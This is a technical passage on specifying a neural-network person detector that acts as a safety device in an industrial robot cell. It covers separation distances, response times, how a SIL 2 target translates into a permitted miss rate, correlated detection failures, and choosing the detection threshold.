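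The developer also has to decide whether the detector must find hands or only bodies. Detecting only bodies is easier, but the robot must then be further away, because an arm can reach ahead of the body.

### The operating domain

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the developer claims the detector works. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 advises bounding it as precisely as possible, through either the inputs or a profile of real use, and checking early whether the data match it.

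Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson describe their domain at two levels. The semantic level covers the scene, a mostly unchanging indoor entrance with people passing through it. The syntactic level covers the image format, 160 by 160 pixels in colour. Ordinary software can check the format of every image, but only parts of the scene are as easy to check. A light sensor can confirm that the illumination is within the stated range (the thesis recommends 600 to 900 lux), but no simple instrument can detect that a visitor's coat is unlike any in the training data.

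For each condition, the developer should therefore note whether it is kept true by a sensor, by a rule that the operator enforces, or by nothing. The conditions that nothing keeps true are the dangerous ones. In the cell, the operator can require employees to wear overalls, but nobody can fully control what a delivery driver wears, so the domain has to include unfamiliar clothing.

### The zone and the separation distance

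The outer edge of the monitored zone must be far enough away for the robot to stop before the person arrives. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the 2024 formula:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance between the edge of the detection zone and the hazard zone. K is the approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for hands and arms, though designers can use 1.6 when S exceeds half a metre. T is the overall system response time, from sensor actuation until the robot has stopped. D_DS is the reaching distance, or how far a part of the body can get past the device before the device responds. Z is the sum of supplementary distances, such as an allowance for measurement error. The 2010 edition called S the minimum distance and D_DS the intrusion distance, and many manuals still use those names.

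The cell takes 0.3 seconds to detect a person and 0.5 seconds to stop, so K × T is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 metres. The allowances below come from a DGUV example in which a camera system or 3D scanner hangs above an industrial robot.

| Term | Distance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K × T | 1.28 m | Walking for 0.8 s |
| Reaching distance | 0.85 m | An outstretched arm that the device may not detect |
| Position error | 0.05 m | The device locates the person inexactly |
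| Detection capability | 0.20 m | The body may have to be this far inside the zone before the device responds |
| S | 2.38 m | |

The allowances almost double the distance. A device with a detection capability of 55 millimetres, which reliably detects an upper arm, would need only 0.39 metres for reach, and S would fall to 1.77 metres.

The last two allowances are doubtful for a learned detector, because DGUV took them from devices that measure positions directly. A network might not respond until most of the body is in view. A single camera has to infer where a person is, for instance from where the feet appear in the image, and a pallet that hides the feet could easily cause an error of more than five centimetres. The developer has to measure both values.

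Walking speed has better support. A DGUV study of 20 people assembling parts beside a virtual robot confirmed the figure of 1.6 metres per second. The study was small and provides little evidence about people in a hurry. Someone jogging at 3 metres per second would cover the full 2.38 metres in 0.8 seconds, just as the robot stops, leaving no reserve for an outstretched arm.

Zones can also contain hidden assumptions about object size. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory cell in which a network computes from 3D data how much of a zone is occupied. The robot stops if the share in the inner zone exceeds 0.1 per cent, and slows to 70 per cent of its speed if only the outer zone is occupied. This rule is testable, but it makes the smallest detectable object grow with the zone. If the share refers to volume, 0.1 per cent of a two-cubic-metre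 zone is two litres, about the volume of a forearm and hand. In a zone of 20 cubic metres it would be 20 litres, about a quarter of an adult's volume. The paper presents the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

### The latest moment of detection

The 0.3 seconds start when the person crosses the edge of the zone and end when the detector's output changes. At 10 images a second, someone may cross just after the camera has taken an image, so the first image that shows them can come 0.1 seconds later. Two more follow at 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. If the computer needs 0.05 seconds per image, the result from the third comes too late, and the detector can use only two. Requiring three images to agree would take a faster camera or a longer T, and each 0.1 seconds added to T moves the edge of the zone out by 16 centimetres.

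In 0.3 seconds a person walks 0.48 metres, so the output must change while they are still 1.9 metres from the robot's reach. If the detector first responds at 1.5 metres, it has found the person by the usual standards of computer vision. But in the 0.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, they come within 0.7 metres, close enough for an arm to reach the moving robot, so the entry counts as a missed detection. The draft of IEC 62998-1 also counts failure to perform the function within the stated response time as a failure to danger.

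The stopping time, T, needs a margin too. If the builder measures T, ISO 13855 requires using the highest of ten measurements, according to Pilz. If the builder calculates T, the sum includes the response time of the safety-related devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance factor.

### A blinded or failed camera

A camera can stop seeing people in several ways. A loose cable can cut off the images, and a software fault can repeat the last image, which may show an empty cell. Low sun can turn part of the picture white, dust can dim it over weeks, and a forklift can knock the camera so that it points past the opening. In most of these cases the network still produces a person-detection score, which may well be low enough for the robot to keep moving.

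The requirement therefore needs a definition of a valid image that ordinary software can check. An image could count as valid if its time stamp is new, its brightness is within the stated range, and fixed markers on the floor appear at their expected positions. The markers would reveal a displaced camera and, with a contrast check, a dirty lens.

The deadline for switching off after valid images stop can be the same as for detecting a person. If the output switches off no later than 0.3 seconds after the last valid image, someone who enters immediately after that image is as well protected as anyone else.

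The robot must also stay stopped. ISO 13855 requires measures against an unexpected restart wherever a person can be completely inside the safeguarded space. These measures matter especially with a learned detector, which may stop detecting someone who has sat down behind the robot. The cell therefore needs a manual reset button that nobody can reach from inside.

### How standards specify conventional sensors

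For light curtains and laser scanners, the product standard IEC 61496 already provides most of this specification by using a test piece, such as the technician's rod, to represent the person. ISO defines the detection zone as the area where the device detects that piece. For whole-body detection, the test piece may have a diameter of up to 200 millimetres. According to the introduction to the draft of IEC 62998-1, the guidance in IEC 61496 is clear but limited to typical indoor industrial conditions and to adult body parts described by geometry and reflectivity.

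This method fails for a detector that has to recognise people. A network that has learned to distinguish people from pallets may correctly ignore a plain cylinder. Another may respond to the cylinder and still miss a kneeling worker. A mannequin is a better test object, but a test with one mannequin in one set of clothes gives little evidence of how well the detector will recognise people who look different.

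For devices that have no product standard of their own, IEC's *Application of protective equipment to detect the presence of persons* (July 2026), the second edition of IEC 62046, describes suitability as the sole protection against a machine hazard as "unknown". It advises selecting such devices only after adequate research. It also warns that a SIL or PL is not enough to show that a device is suitable as a safeguard.

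### What IEC 62998-1 adds

IEC 62998-1 is meant to fill this gap between the product standards and the general functional safety standards. It has been a technical specification since 2019 and, according to the scope published by BSI, applies only where a product standard is missing or incomplete. It defines performance classes for sensors that correspond to SIL and PL, so the developer of the cell can look up the class for SIL 2 or PL d. To prevent misuse, it makes no connection to the device types of IEC 61496.

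The specification emphasizes the dependability of the detection capability, meaning that the sensor still detects people when it has to, despite dust, heat, vibration or changing light. It sets environmental conditions and tests for indoor and outdoor use, taken mainly from general environmental standards. For the cell, the requirement that the sensor work in the factory becomes a list of environmental influences, each with limits and a test.

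The draft of the next edition would make the specification a full international standard. National committees could vote on it from 6 February to 1 May 2026, and the European version is due in September 2027. The draft applies whenever sensors protect people, not only when product standards are missing or incomplete, and it adds requirements on radiation from sensors and on security vulnerabilities. A new annex on "models" covers simulation and descriptive models of sensors, not trained networks.

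Two of the draft's tables matter more for a learned detector. One limits how often environmental influences may cause a loss of detection at high demand, and the other sets a minimum probability that the sensor's measurements or decisions must reach. IEC 61508 has nothing comparable for systematic failures. The cover warns against using the draft as a reference, so a developer can prepare for these limits but cannot yet claim to meet them.

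Part 3 of the series addresses algorithms, because the first assessments under Part 1 showed that developers needed more guidance on them. It has one flowchart for algorithms based on requirements and another for algorithms based on training data. Like TR 5469, it gives guidance but does not set requirements for a specific design.

### Why a training set is a poor substitute for a specification

Without a specification of what counts as a person, a developer might let the training images define it. TR 5469 lists this problem under the heading "Non-existence of an a priori specification".

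Example images alone do not settle how to label borderline cases. If one annotator marks a boot sticking out from behind a pallet as a person and another does not, the network learns a mixture of both labelling practices. An automotive example in TR 5469 therefore includes the labelling rules in the specification. These rules cover partly hidden objects and require two independent annotators for every image, with a third for a random 10 per cent.

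A collection of images also does not show what is missing from it. The first data set in the Swedish thesis contained 1,800 images of three people and of backgrounds, objects and noise, but the system had to refuse everybody outside a small authorised group. The thesis acknowledges that the range of possible scenes was broad even though the group was small. In the cell, nobody would notice that 50,000 images included no crawling people unless crawling was on a list.

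According to TR 5469, training images added to address one risk have an uncertain effect and can interfere with the measures against other risks. For example, extra pictures of kneeling workers may make the detector worse at finding people with boxes. In conventional software, an engineer can usually add a measure against one risk and test it separately.

The specification must exist separately from the data and the trained network so that the developer can check both against it. TR 5469 offers four criteria for the data: every scenario from the hazard analysis has data, the data cover each scenario's reasonable variations, the data are numerous and diverse enough, and results stay stable across inputs that a human would group together. No specification can list every garment or every angle of light, so the network still needs varied data for what the specification leaves out.

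### The warehouse robot in TR 5469

Annex B.3 of TR 5469 applies these ideas to a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses the robot's camera images to compute a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Ordinary software converts this into a 3D view and sends a protective stop to the motor if the safety conditions are violated. Only the network and its depth image are at usage level A1, and existing standards cover the rest. The robot's other safety functions, such as speed limitation, use no machine learning.

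The annex lists properties that the network should have, including robustness and verifiability, and turns each into questions. For verifiability, it works out the criteria at the output stage. They can be transferred to the robot cell as follows:

| Question in TR 5469 | Criteria in TR 5469 | Possible form in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| How do testers assess performance? | Figures per pixel, image, sequence and data set | Share of entries detected within 0.3 s |
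| How does this relate to existing sensor standards? | Documents that trace each requirement | A link from each relevant clause of IEC 62998-1 to a test |
| Could combinations of factors cause surprises? | Test plans, independent review, statistical analysis, qualified tools | Kneeling, dim light and grey overalls tested together |
| When is verification complete? | Stopping criteria set in advance | Number of test entries fixed before the first test |

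The example contains no numbers, so two developers could still choose very different limits. It also shows the analysis of only one property in detail, and its conclusion that the network is in class II depends on the same analysis of the others.

Its network also has an easier task than the cell's detector. Distance is a physical quantity, so a tester can place an object three metres away and check the depth image against a tape measure. The robot can stop for any object, so test pieces can still be used to check detection. A depth network in the cell would react to every pallet, just like a light curtain. The cell's detector has to decide whether an object is a person, and the only reference for that is human judgement, as set down in the labelling rules.

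### A requirement for the robot cell

A limit on missed detections needs the right unit. In an aviation example from *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a learned system has to detect a certain kind of sign while an aircraft taxis, and its average probability of missing the sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Misses are counted per operation, however many images the camera takes, just as misses in the cell are counted per entry.

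An average miss rate can hide a rare condition in which the detector always fails. If one entry in 10,000 is by a crawling person and the detector never finds them, the average miss rate rises by only 10⁻⁴, but in this cell the detector would miss a crawling person about once a year. The sample requirement below therefore limits the miss rate both on average and in each listed condition. In it, p is the permitted miss rate per entry, which the developer has to derive from the SIL 2 target. The values for visibility, light and pallet height, and the factor of ten, are illustrative.

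| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Person | Anyone aged 14 or over who is walking, standing, kneeling, crouching, crawling or lying, with or without a load, in any clothing, with at least a third of the body outline visible |
| Operating domain | Indoors, 600 to 900 lux, fixed camera, pallets up to 1.2 m high, approach at up to 1.6 m/s |
| Zone | Starts at least 2.38 m from the robot's reach; the developer recalculates this after measuring the position error and the depth of entry needed for detection |
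| Latest detection | Output off within 0.3 s of the person crossing the edge; anything later is a missed detection |
| Stop | Robot at rest within a further 0.5 s, taking the highest of ten measurements |
| Blinded or failed camera | Output off within 0.3 s of the last valid image, and whenever the light leaves the stated range |
| Restart | Only by manual reset from outside the zone |
| Miss rate | Below p per entry on average, and below 10p in every listed posture, clothing group and light condition |

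## Turning the safety target into a miss rate

The sample requirement for the robot cell still depends on an unknown, p, the share of entries in which the detector is allowed to miss the person. SIL 2 allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and p follows from this limit by simple arithmetic. This value is so small that specialists disagree about whether missed detections should count towards the limit.

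### The error budget

The robot can keep moving towards a person because a part has failed or because the detector has missed them. The two rates add up:

PFH = hardware failure rate + r × p

Here r is the number of entries per hour. A welded contactor stays welded until someone notices, and with two entries an hour a person will soon walk in, so the hardware failure rate counts in full. A missed detection affects only one entry, so the number of misses per hour is r times p.

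Suppose the builder gives half of the limit to each. The camera, computer, controller and contactors together then have 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and missed detections have the same. At two entries an hour:

p < 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 2 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷

The detector may therefore miss one entry in four million. At 11,680 entries a year, the cell would average one miss in 342 years, and a thousand such cells would average about three a year. The sample requirement also allows a miss rate of ten times p in any single listed condition, so the limit for kneeling people, for example, is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

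The even split is a choice, but giving the detector a larger share gains little. If the hardware got only a tenth of the limit, p would rise to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, less than double its value under the even split. Giving the hardware a larger share has a greater effect. Three average PL d parts total 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which leaves 5 × 10⁻⁸ for misses and lowers p to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The cell therefore needs better hardware than PL d requires. Stubenrauch and Sixt (2014), in *Changes to IEC 61496 and EN 61496-1*, a white paper from the sensor maker SICK, likewise advise keeping a light curtain's failure rate below the limit for its level, because the rest of the chain adds its own failures.

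The budget is stricter than "SIL 2" may suggest to someone who knows the standard's other scale, which limits failures per demand for rarely needed functions. On that scale, SIL 2 allows between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100. A developer who applied that range to the cell would accept 12 to 117 missed people a year. According to Adler and Klaes in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, even SIL 4 on that scale allows 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. That is at least 40 times the cell's budget.

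### Entry rate and avoidance

The permitted miss rate depends heavily on how often people enter. In each row below, missed detections get half of the PFH limit.

| Situation | Entries per hour | PFH limit | Permitted miss rate per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per 16-hour day | 0.0625 | 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One entry every two hours | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Example cell | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
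| Busier cell, now PL e | 5 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

Going from two entries an hour to five makes the requirement 25 times stricter. A factor of 2.5 comes from the additional entries and a factor of 10 from the resulting move to PL e. Changing the layout so that people have less reason to enter may be cheaper than improving the network.

Not every missed person gets hurt. The robot may be at the far end of its range, or the person may see it coming and step back. If a is the share of missed people who escape harm anyway, the limit becomes:

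p < 5 × 10⁻⁷ / (r × (1 − a))

If half of them escape, p doubles to 5 × 10⁻⁷. If nine in ten escape, it rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

However, the risk assessment may already have used this argument. IEC's technical report *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024) treats exposure, demand rate and the probability of avoiding harm as parameters for assigning the required level. In the risk graph for the cell, the fast robot was rated P2, meaning that people can hardly avoid it. A builder who then claims that nine in ten people escape contradicts the rating that led to PL d.

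With a slow robot, the builder could have chosen P1. The risk graph would then give PL c with a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and p would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. Applying the nine-in-ten argument as well would raise p to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, thirty times the cell's budget, because it would count the same fact twice. Similarly, a builder may leave out entries that occur while the robot has no power, but only if the exposure rating hasn't already accounted for them. The safest course is to set a to zero, since PFH measures failures of the safety function, not injuries.

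### From images to entries

Developers usually measure how often a detector misses a person in a single image. If one detection is enough to stop the robot, the detector misses an entry into the cell only if it misses the person in every image that arrives in time. If misses in different images were independent, a miss rate of q per image would give a miss rate of qⁿ per entry over n images.

At 10 images a second, the cell's detector can use only two images before the 0.3 seconds are over. A miss rate of 1 per cent per image would then give a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ per entry, which is 400 times the budget. A camera with 20 images a second would provide five images, with no time to spare. The same 1 per cent would then give 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is 1/2,500 of the budget. With five images, even a miss rate of 4.7 per cent per image would meet the budget.

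This calculation is wrong for a real detector because its misses on five images of the same person are not independent. Suppose one entry in 10,000 involves a person whom the network misses in 99 per cent of images, such as someone crawling in a grey raincoat. The chance of missing this person in all five images is 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent. The miss rate over all entries is therefore about 9.5 × 10⁻⁵. At two entries an hour, that is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, about 380 times the budget of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

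The other 9,999 entries contribute almost nothing to this result. The rare person also barely affects the usual statistics, raising the average miss rate per image only from 1.00 to 1.01 per cent.

If fᵢ is the share of entries by people of type i, and qᵢ is the miss rate per image for that type, the miss rate per entry is:

p = f₁q₁ⁿ + f₂q₂ⁿ + f₃q₃ⁿ + …

Adding images quickly shrinks the terms with a small q but hardly changes those with a q close to 1. With 50 images instead of five, the person in the raincoat would still go undetected 61 per cent of the time, and the cell would exceed its budget by a factor of 240. To stay within the budget with five images, no more than one entry in 3.8 million could be such a person. The developer therefore gains more from finding out who the hard cases are, and how often they appear, than from reducing an average miss rate that is already low.

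A detector can also miss an ordinary person in several images in a row. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes such runs of misses to hidden features of the object and its surroundings, which change slowly and largely determine whether a detector responds. It models this by giving each object a state, "detectable" or not, that can persist from one image to the next. In one example from a data set of road scenes, the detector loses a vehicle it had been following for some time and finds it again after three time steps. At the cell's 10 images a second, a gap of three images would use up the entire 0.3 seconds.

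Suppose that 1 per cent of images fall into runs of misses, and that a run lasts five images on average. The chance that a run covers the first image is 0.01, and the chance that it continues through the next four is 0.8⁴. The miss rate is therefore 4.1 × 10⁻³ per entry, or about 48 missed people a year. The table compares this with the other cases, all with a miss rate of about 1 per cent per image and five images per entry.

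| How the misses occur | Miss rate per entry | Misses per hour | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,500 times better |
| Independently, plus one entry in 10,000 missed in 99% of images | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 380 times worse |
| In runs that last five images on average | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.2 × 10⁻³ | 16,000 times worse |
| One person in 100 missed in every image | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻² | 40,000 times worse |

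The same miss rate per image can therefore give results that differ by a factor of a hundred million. A developer cannot tell whether the detector meets the safety target without knowing how the misses are correlated.

Vehicle engineers often cover short detection gaps with a tracker, a program that stores objects detected in earlier images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops the car only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A tracker helps much less in the robot cell. It can bridge a gap after the first detection, which helps with someone already inside the zone, but it has no record of a person who has just crossed the edge.

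The developer therefore has to count misses per entry and test with many different people. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues point out in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), a paper from the automotive supplier Bosch, that recorded sequences consist of very similar images. If 50,000 test images come from 100 entries, they count as 100 trials of the detector, not 50,000.

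### Published miss rates

Developers can't directly compare published miss rates for person detectors with the budget. Pedestrian detection benchmarks commonly report the log-average miss rate. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) defines this as the average of the miss rates at nine detector settings, ranging from one false detection per 100 images to one per image. In a cell with 10 images a second, even the strictest of these settings would produce a false detection every ten seconds. A fixed indoor scene probably causes fewer false detections than a busy street, but at the published settings they might still keep the robot from getting much work done. At a setting with fewer false detections, the detector would miss more people.

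Other features of the benchmark make the detector look worse than it would be in the cell. A person counts as missed if the detector's box overlaps the true box by half or less, even though a badly placed box would often stop the robot just as well. Willers and colleagues add that the common metrics give a pedestrian 500 metres away the same weight as one directly in front of the car.

Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate for common tasks between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures to reduce errors. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) study driverless freight trains. They conclude from published reports that no single camera-based detection channel had a miss probability below 0.02, whether it used a neural network or conventional image processing.

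These measured rates date from 2022 and 2023, and newer detectors may well be better. Two figures from 2025 and 2026, in the taxiing-aircraft example and the Swedish thesis on a camera-controlled gate, are limits that developers set for their own systems.

| Figure | Value | Compared with 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Common classification tasks (Adler and Klaes) | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ per decision | 4,000 to 400,000 times higher |
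| Best camera channel for obstacles (Gleirscher and colleagues) | 0.02 per decision | 80,000 times higher |
| Limit for missed signs in the aviation example, 2025 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation | 800 times higher |
| Limit for wrong admissions in the Swedish thesis, 2026 | 0.01 per unauthorised person | 40,000 times higher |

The measured rates apply to single decisions, so the miss rate per entry to the cell again depends on how correlated the misses are. With five independent images, a miss rate of 2 per cent per image would become 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ per entry, well within the budget. If the detector always misses the same 2 per cent of people, the rate per entry stays at 2 per cent. Even a detector with a hundredth of that miss rate would then exceed the budget by a factor of 800.

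A detector with a demonstrated miss rate of 10⁻³ per entry would be good by these standards, but it would stay within the budget only if people entered the cell no more than once every 2,000 hours, or about three times a year.

### Whether missed detections belong in the PFH

The budget is so far out of reach that it matters a great deal whether it applies. The usual PFH calculation omits missed detections. Suppose the cell's hardware has a PFH of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and its detector misses one person in a thousand. The calculation puts the function in the SIL 2 band, although the function fails to stop the robot 2 × 10⁻³ times an hour because of missed detections, which is 2,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Specialists have proposed four ways to deal with this omission.

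### Including misses in the sum

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, would add the misses to the PFH, as in the derivation above. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland. They argue that a neural network is a statistical model, similar in principle to a straight line fitted to a set of points. Such a fit always leaves some error, and its parameters depend on the sample used. The network will therefore make wrong decisions with some probability, which should take up part of the budget for random failures.

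Gleirscher and colleagues did this calculation for their freight train. They assumed that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice in 24 hours, and set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A module with two detection channels that each independently miss 4 per cent of obstacles misses 0.16 per cent. That gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, although the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵. Both figures are at least 600 times the limit. The design meets the limit only when the calculation combines three such modules, again assuming that their misses are independent.

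The case for this approach is that the person in the cell faces the total risk, whatever its cause. It also gives the developer a number that a test can refute. The main difficulty is determining that number. Braband and Schäbe require representative training data and an error probability that can be calculated well. Their own worked example, which they call academic, meets these conditions because it sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single quantity with a known distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of all the people who might walk into a robot cell, which is a good reason to distrust a precise value for p. A developer can still try to show that p is below a limit under stated conditions.

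### Keeping detection capability separate

The standards for protective devices treat detection ability separately from failure rate. According to Stubenrauch and Sixt, SIL and PL do not fully cover what a light curtain must be able to do, such as cope with sunlight, reflections and misalignment. IEC 61496-1 therefore links each safety level to a device type, and a device must meet the requirements of both. Since May 2015, a machine builder who follows the harmonised European standards cannot use a Type 2 light curtain for PL d, however low its failure rate.

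The device must pass the detection tests under the worst conditions. For cameras that watch for objects in front of a patterned background, IEC (2022) requires the supplier to consider black, white and retroreflective test pieces and to guard against camouflage, where an object looks like the background. The device must detect the test piece anywhere in the zone, at rest or moving at up to 1.6 metres per second. If it always detects the test piece, there is no miss rate to add to the PFH.

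This approach works well when engineers know the worst case, as they do for a light curtain. For a neural network, nobody can say with certainty which person will be hardest to detect. The camera specification also omits the IEC requirements that a learned detector would need, because its scope excludes complex classification of the detected object.

The sensor standards also use some probabilities. The 2025 edition of the laser scanner standard changed the minimum probability of detection for Type 2 devices, according to IEC (2025). IEC 62998-1 covers telling people apart from other objects. In the draft of its next edition, IEC treats detection capability as part of systematic capability, the confidence that a device is sufficiently free of systematic faults for its SIL. But an annex to the draft lists the demand rates behind its limits on loss of detection, as the 2019 edition already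 did. So the committee also calculated from demand rates, although it kept the result separate from the PFH.

### Treating misses as systematic failures

IEC 61508 treats a miss as a systematic failure and assigns it no rate. Other industries follow the same principle for software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) cites two American standards. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, software errors cannot be quantified in the same way as random hardware failures. The military standard MIL-STD-882E rules out historical data as a basis for the failure probability of a single software function. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies the principle to AI. It recommends adapting the methods used for conventional software, where developers meet higher SILs by using more rigorous techniques.

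Supporters can point out that a miss is repeatable, not random. A measured rate may also create false confidence, because it depends on who happened to take part in the test. A developer with a low miss rate might neglect the specification, the data and the reviews, where most of the causes of misses lie.

However, this position depends on techniques that work, and those in the standards suit hand-written programs. More fundamentally, Adler and Klaes found that the standards never state how effective their software measures have to be, so nobody can check whether a new set of measures for neural networks is as good as the old set for programs. Without a number, a developer might do everything on the list and still produce a detector that misses 1 per cent of people. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* concludes that AI designers need at least a rough idea of the target failure rates, and lists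 them despite the standards' reservations.

### Treating misses as a performance limitation

The car industry deals with misses under ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), its standard for functional insufficiencies. It was published as a publicly available specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. Willers and colleagues treat a detector's failure to see an object as a SOTIF issue because ISO 26262 does not cover it.

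The standard distinguishes between a weakness and the conditions that expose it. In the cell, the weakness might be a poor response to low contrast, and the triggering conditions would be grey overalls, a grey crate and a kneeling worker together. Neither the weakness nor any one of the conditions needs to cause a miss by itself. Developers look for such combinations, change the system or restrict its use, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also look for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of, for example by driving in varied traffic.

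This approach directs the developer's attention to removable causes. A search for triggering conditions might reveal that the problem is a crawling person in a grey raincoat, which a rate of 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ does not show. However, the search may miss some of these conditions. Willers and colleagues warn that people describe situations by their meaning, while a network reacts to pixel values, so developers can hardly identify in advance which rare situations are critical for it. ISO 21448 also has no link to SIL 2, so the developer still has to decide when the remaining risk is small enough. For the cell, this leads back to a limit on misses per hour.

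### What the cell's developer can do

The four positions differ more about where the miss rate belongs than about the work required. The developer can calculate the PFH for the hardware alone, as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 expect, and aim for 5 × 10⁻⁷. The limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per entry then goes into the safety case as a separate acceptance criterion, together with the limit for each listed condition and the search for triggering conditions. An assessor who rejects any rate for systematic failures can ignore that criterion and examine the rest. The developer should still not let the hardware use the whole 10⁻⁶, even though the two figures appear in different places.

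The calculation also shows how much risk reduction must come from outside the network. If the developer can demonstrate only one miss in 1,000 entries, something else has to reduce the remaining risk by a factor of 4,000. This could be a second device that detects people by other means, or a change to the cell that keeps people out while the robot is moving.

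## Choosing the threshold between false stops and missed detections

A detector's miss rate depends on how much evidence the robot needs before it stops. The developer can make the detector miss fewer people without retraining it by lowering this threshold, but the robot will then also stop more often when nobody is there. Someone has to decide how many false stops to accept for a lower miss rate.

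### Scores and thresholds

For each image, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for "person", and ordinary software triggers the protective stop if the score exceeds a threshold. The worker in grey overalls scored 0.31, so a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would have stopped the robot. But a pallet wrapped in crumpled grey film might score 0.35, and the lower threshold would stop the robot for the pallet too. A score of 0.31 does not mean a 31 per cent chance that a person is there unless the developer has calibrated the scores that way, so 0.5 has no special status as a threshold.

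Trying every threshold on the same test images produces a curve that pairs each miss rate with a false-alarm rate. With a threshold near 1, the detector raises almost no false alarms but misses most people. With a threshold near 0, it finds almost everyone but raises many false alarms, for example at shadows. A better network moves the whole curve, while the threshold only selects a point on it.

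*Unsupervised spiking feature learning for event-based pedestrian crossing detection* (2026) reports several operating points for a detector of pedestrians crossing a road in simulated recordings. Reducing false alarms from 10 to 5 per cent of cases without a crossing increases missed crossings from 16.5 to 28.4 per cent. In the robot cell, with ten decisions a second, even the 5 per cent rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds.

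In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) examined the end of the curve that matters for safety, where detectors miss few people. They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and tested them on street images with 348 clearly visible people close enough to matter for emergency braking at 30 km/h. For each detector, they found the highest threshold at which it missed as few of these people as possible, then counted the "ghost detections" at that threshold, which are false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian. The best detector still produced 0.48 per image, which would be almost five a second in the cell. Seven of the 44 missed one of the 348 people even at a threshold of 0.01.

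These network designs date from 2020 or earlier, and a street is far more varied than a fixed indoor scene, so the cell's detector should do much better. The best threshold also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, and this finding is more likely to apply to the cell. A developer therefore cannot copy a threshold from a similar detector or keep the old one after retraining.

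### Why average precision is the wrong guide

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of people found, or one minus the miss rate. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for all thresholds. The mean average precision in most benchmark tables also averages over object classes, and often over how closely the detector's box must fit the object.

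The area under the precision-recall curve hardly depends on the part of the curve that matters for the cell. Precision is never above 1, so the strip between a recall of 0.999 and 1 adds at most 0.001 to the area. A detector that misses one person in a thousand at every threshold therefore loses at most 0.001, and a developer would dismiss the difference between 0.950 and 0.951 as noise. For the cell's budget of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per entry, the strip is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ wide and adds at most that much to the area.

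Precision also depends on how often people appear in the test images. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm in one in 10,000 images without a person. On a test set in which half the images show people, more than 99.9 per cent of its alarms are correct. In the cell, the same detector would cause about 58 false stops a day alongside 32 genuine ones, so only 36 per cent of its stops would be correct.

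*Synthetica* (2024), a paper on training robots with synthetic images, traces average precision to information retrieval, where users accept a few irrelevant results to find one more relevant one. It argues that this trade-off is wrong for robots, because a robot that reaches for an object that isn't there can cause damage. No single average can suit both a gripper, for which false detections are more dangerous, and the cell's protective stop, for which missed detections are more dangerous.

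High overall recall can also hide poor detection of particular kinds of object. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) tests detectors meant to warn visually impaired pedestrians of obstacles. People and cars make up 36.2 per cent of its test objects, so a detector can have high overall recall and still miss every fire hydrant.

The log-average miss rate is closer to what the developer needs, but even its strictest setting allows too many false detections for the cell. Feifel and colleagues found no relationship between this score and the number of ghost detections at the threshold where a detector misses the fewest nearby people. The design with the worst average score included the detector with the fewest ghost detections. The developer should therefore compare detectors' miss rates at the false-stop rate the cell can tolerate.

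### False stops in the robot cell

At 10 images a second, the detector makes 36,000 decisions an hour. A false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ per image gives 3.6 false stops an hour, or about 58 in a 16-hour day. If a worker needs one minute after each stop to check the cell and press the reset button, the robot loses 58 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of its running time. *Sustainability Through Cognition Aware Safety Systems* (Mangler, Diwold and colleagues, 2021) lists further costs of safety stops, including spoiled parts, repairs and penalties for late delivery.

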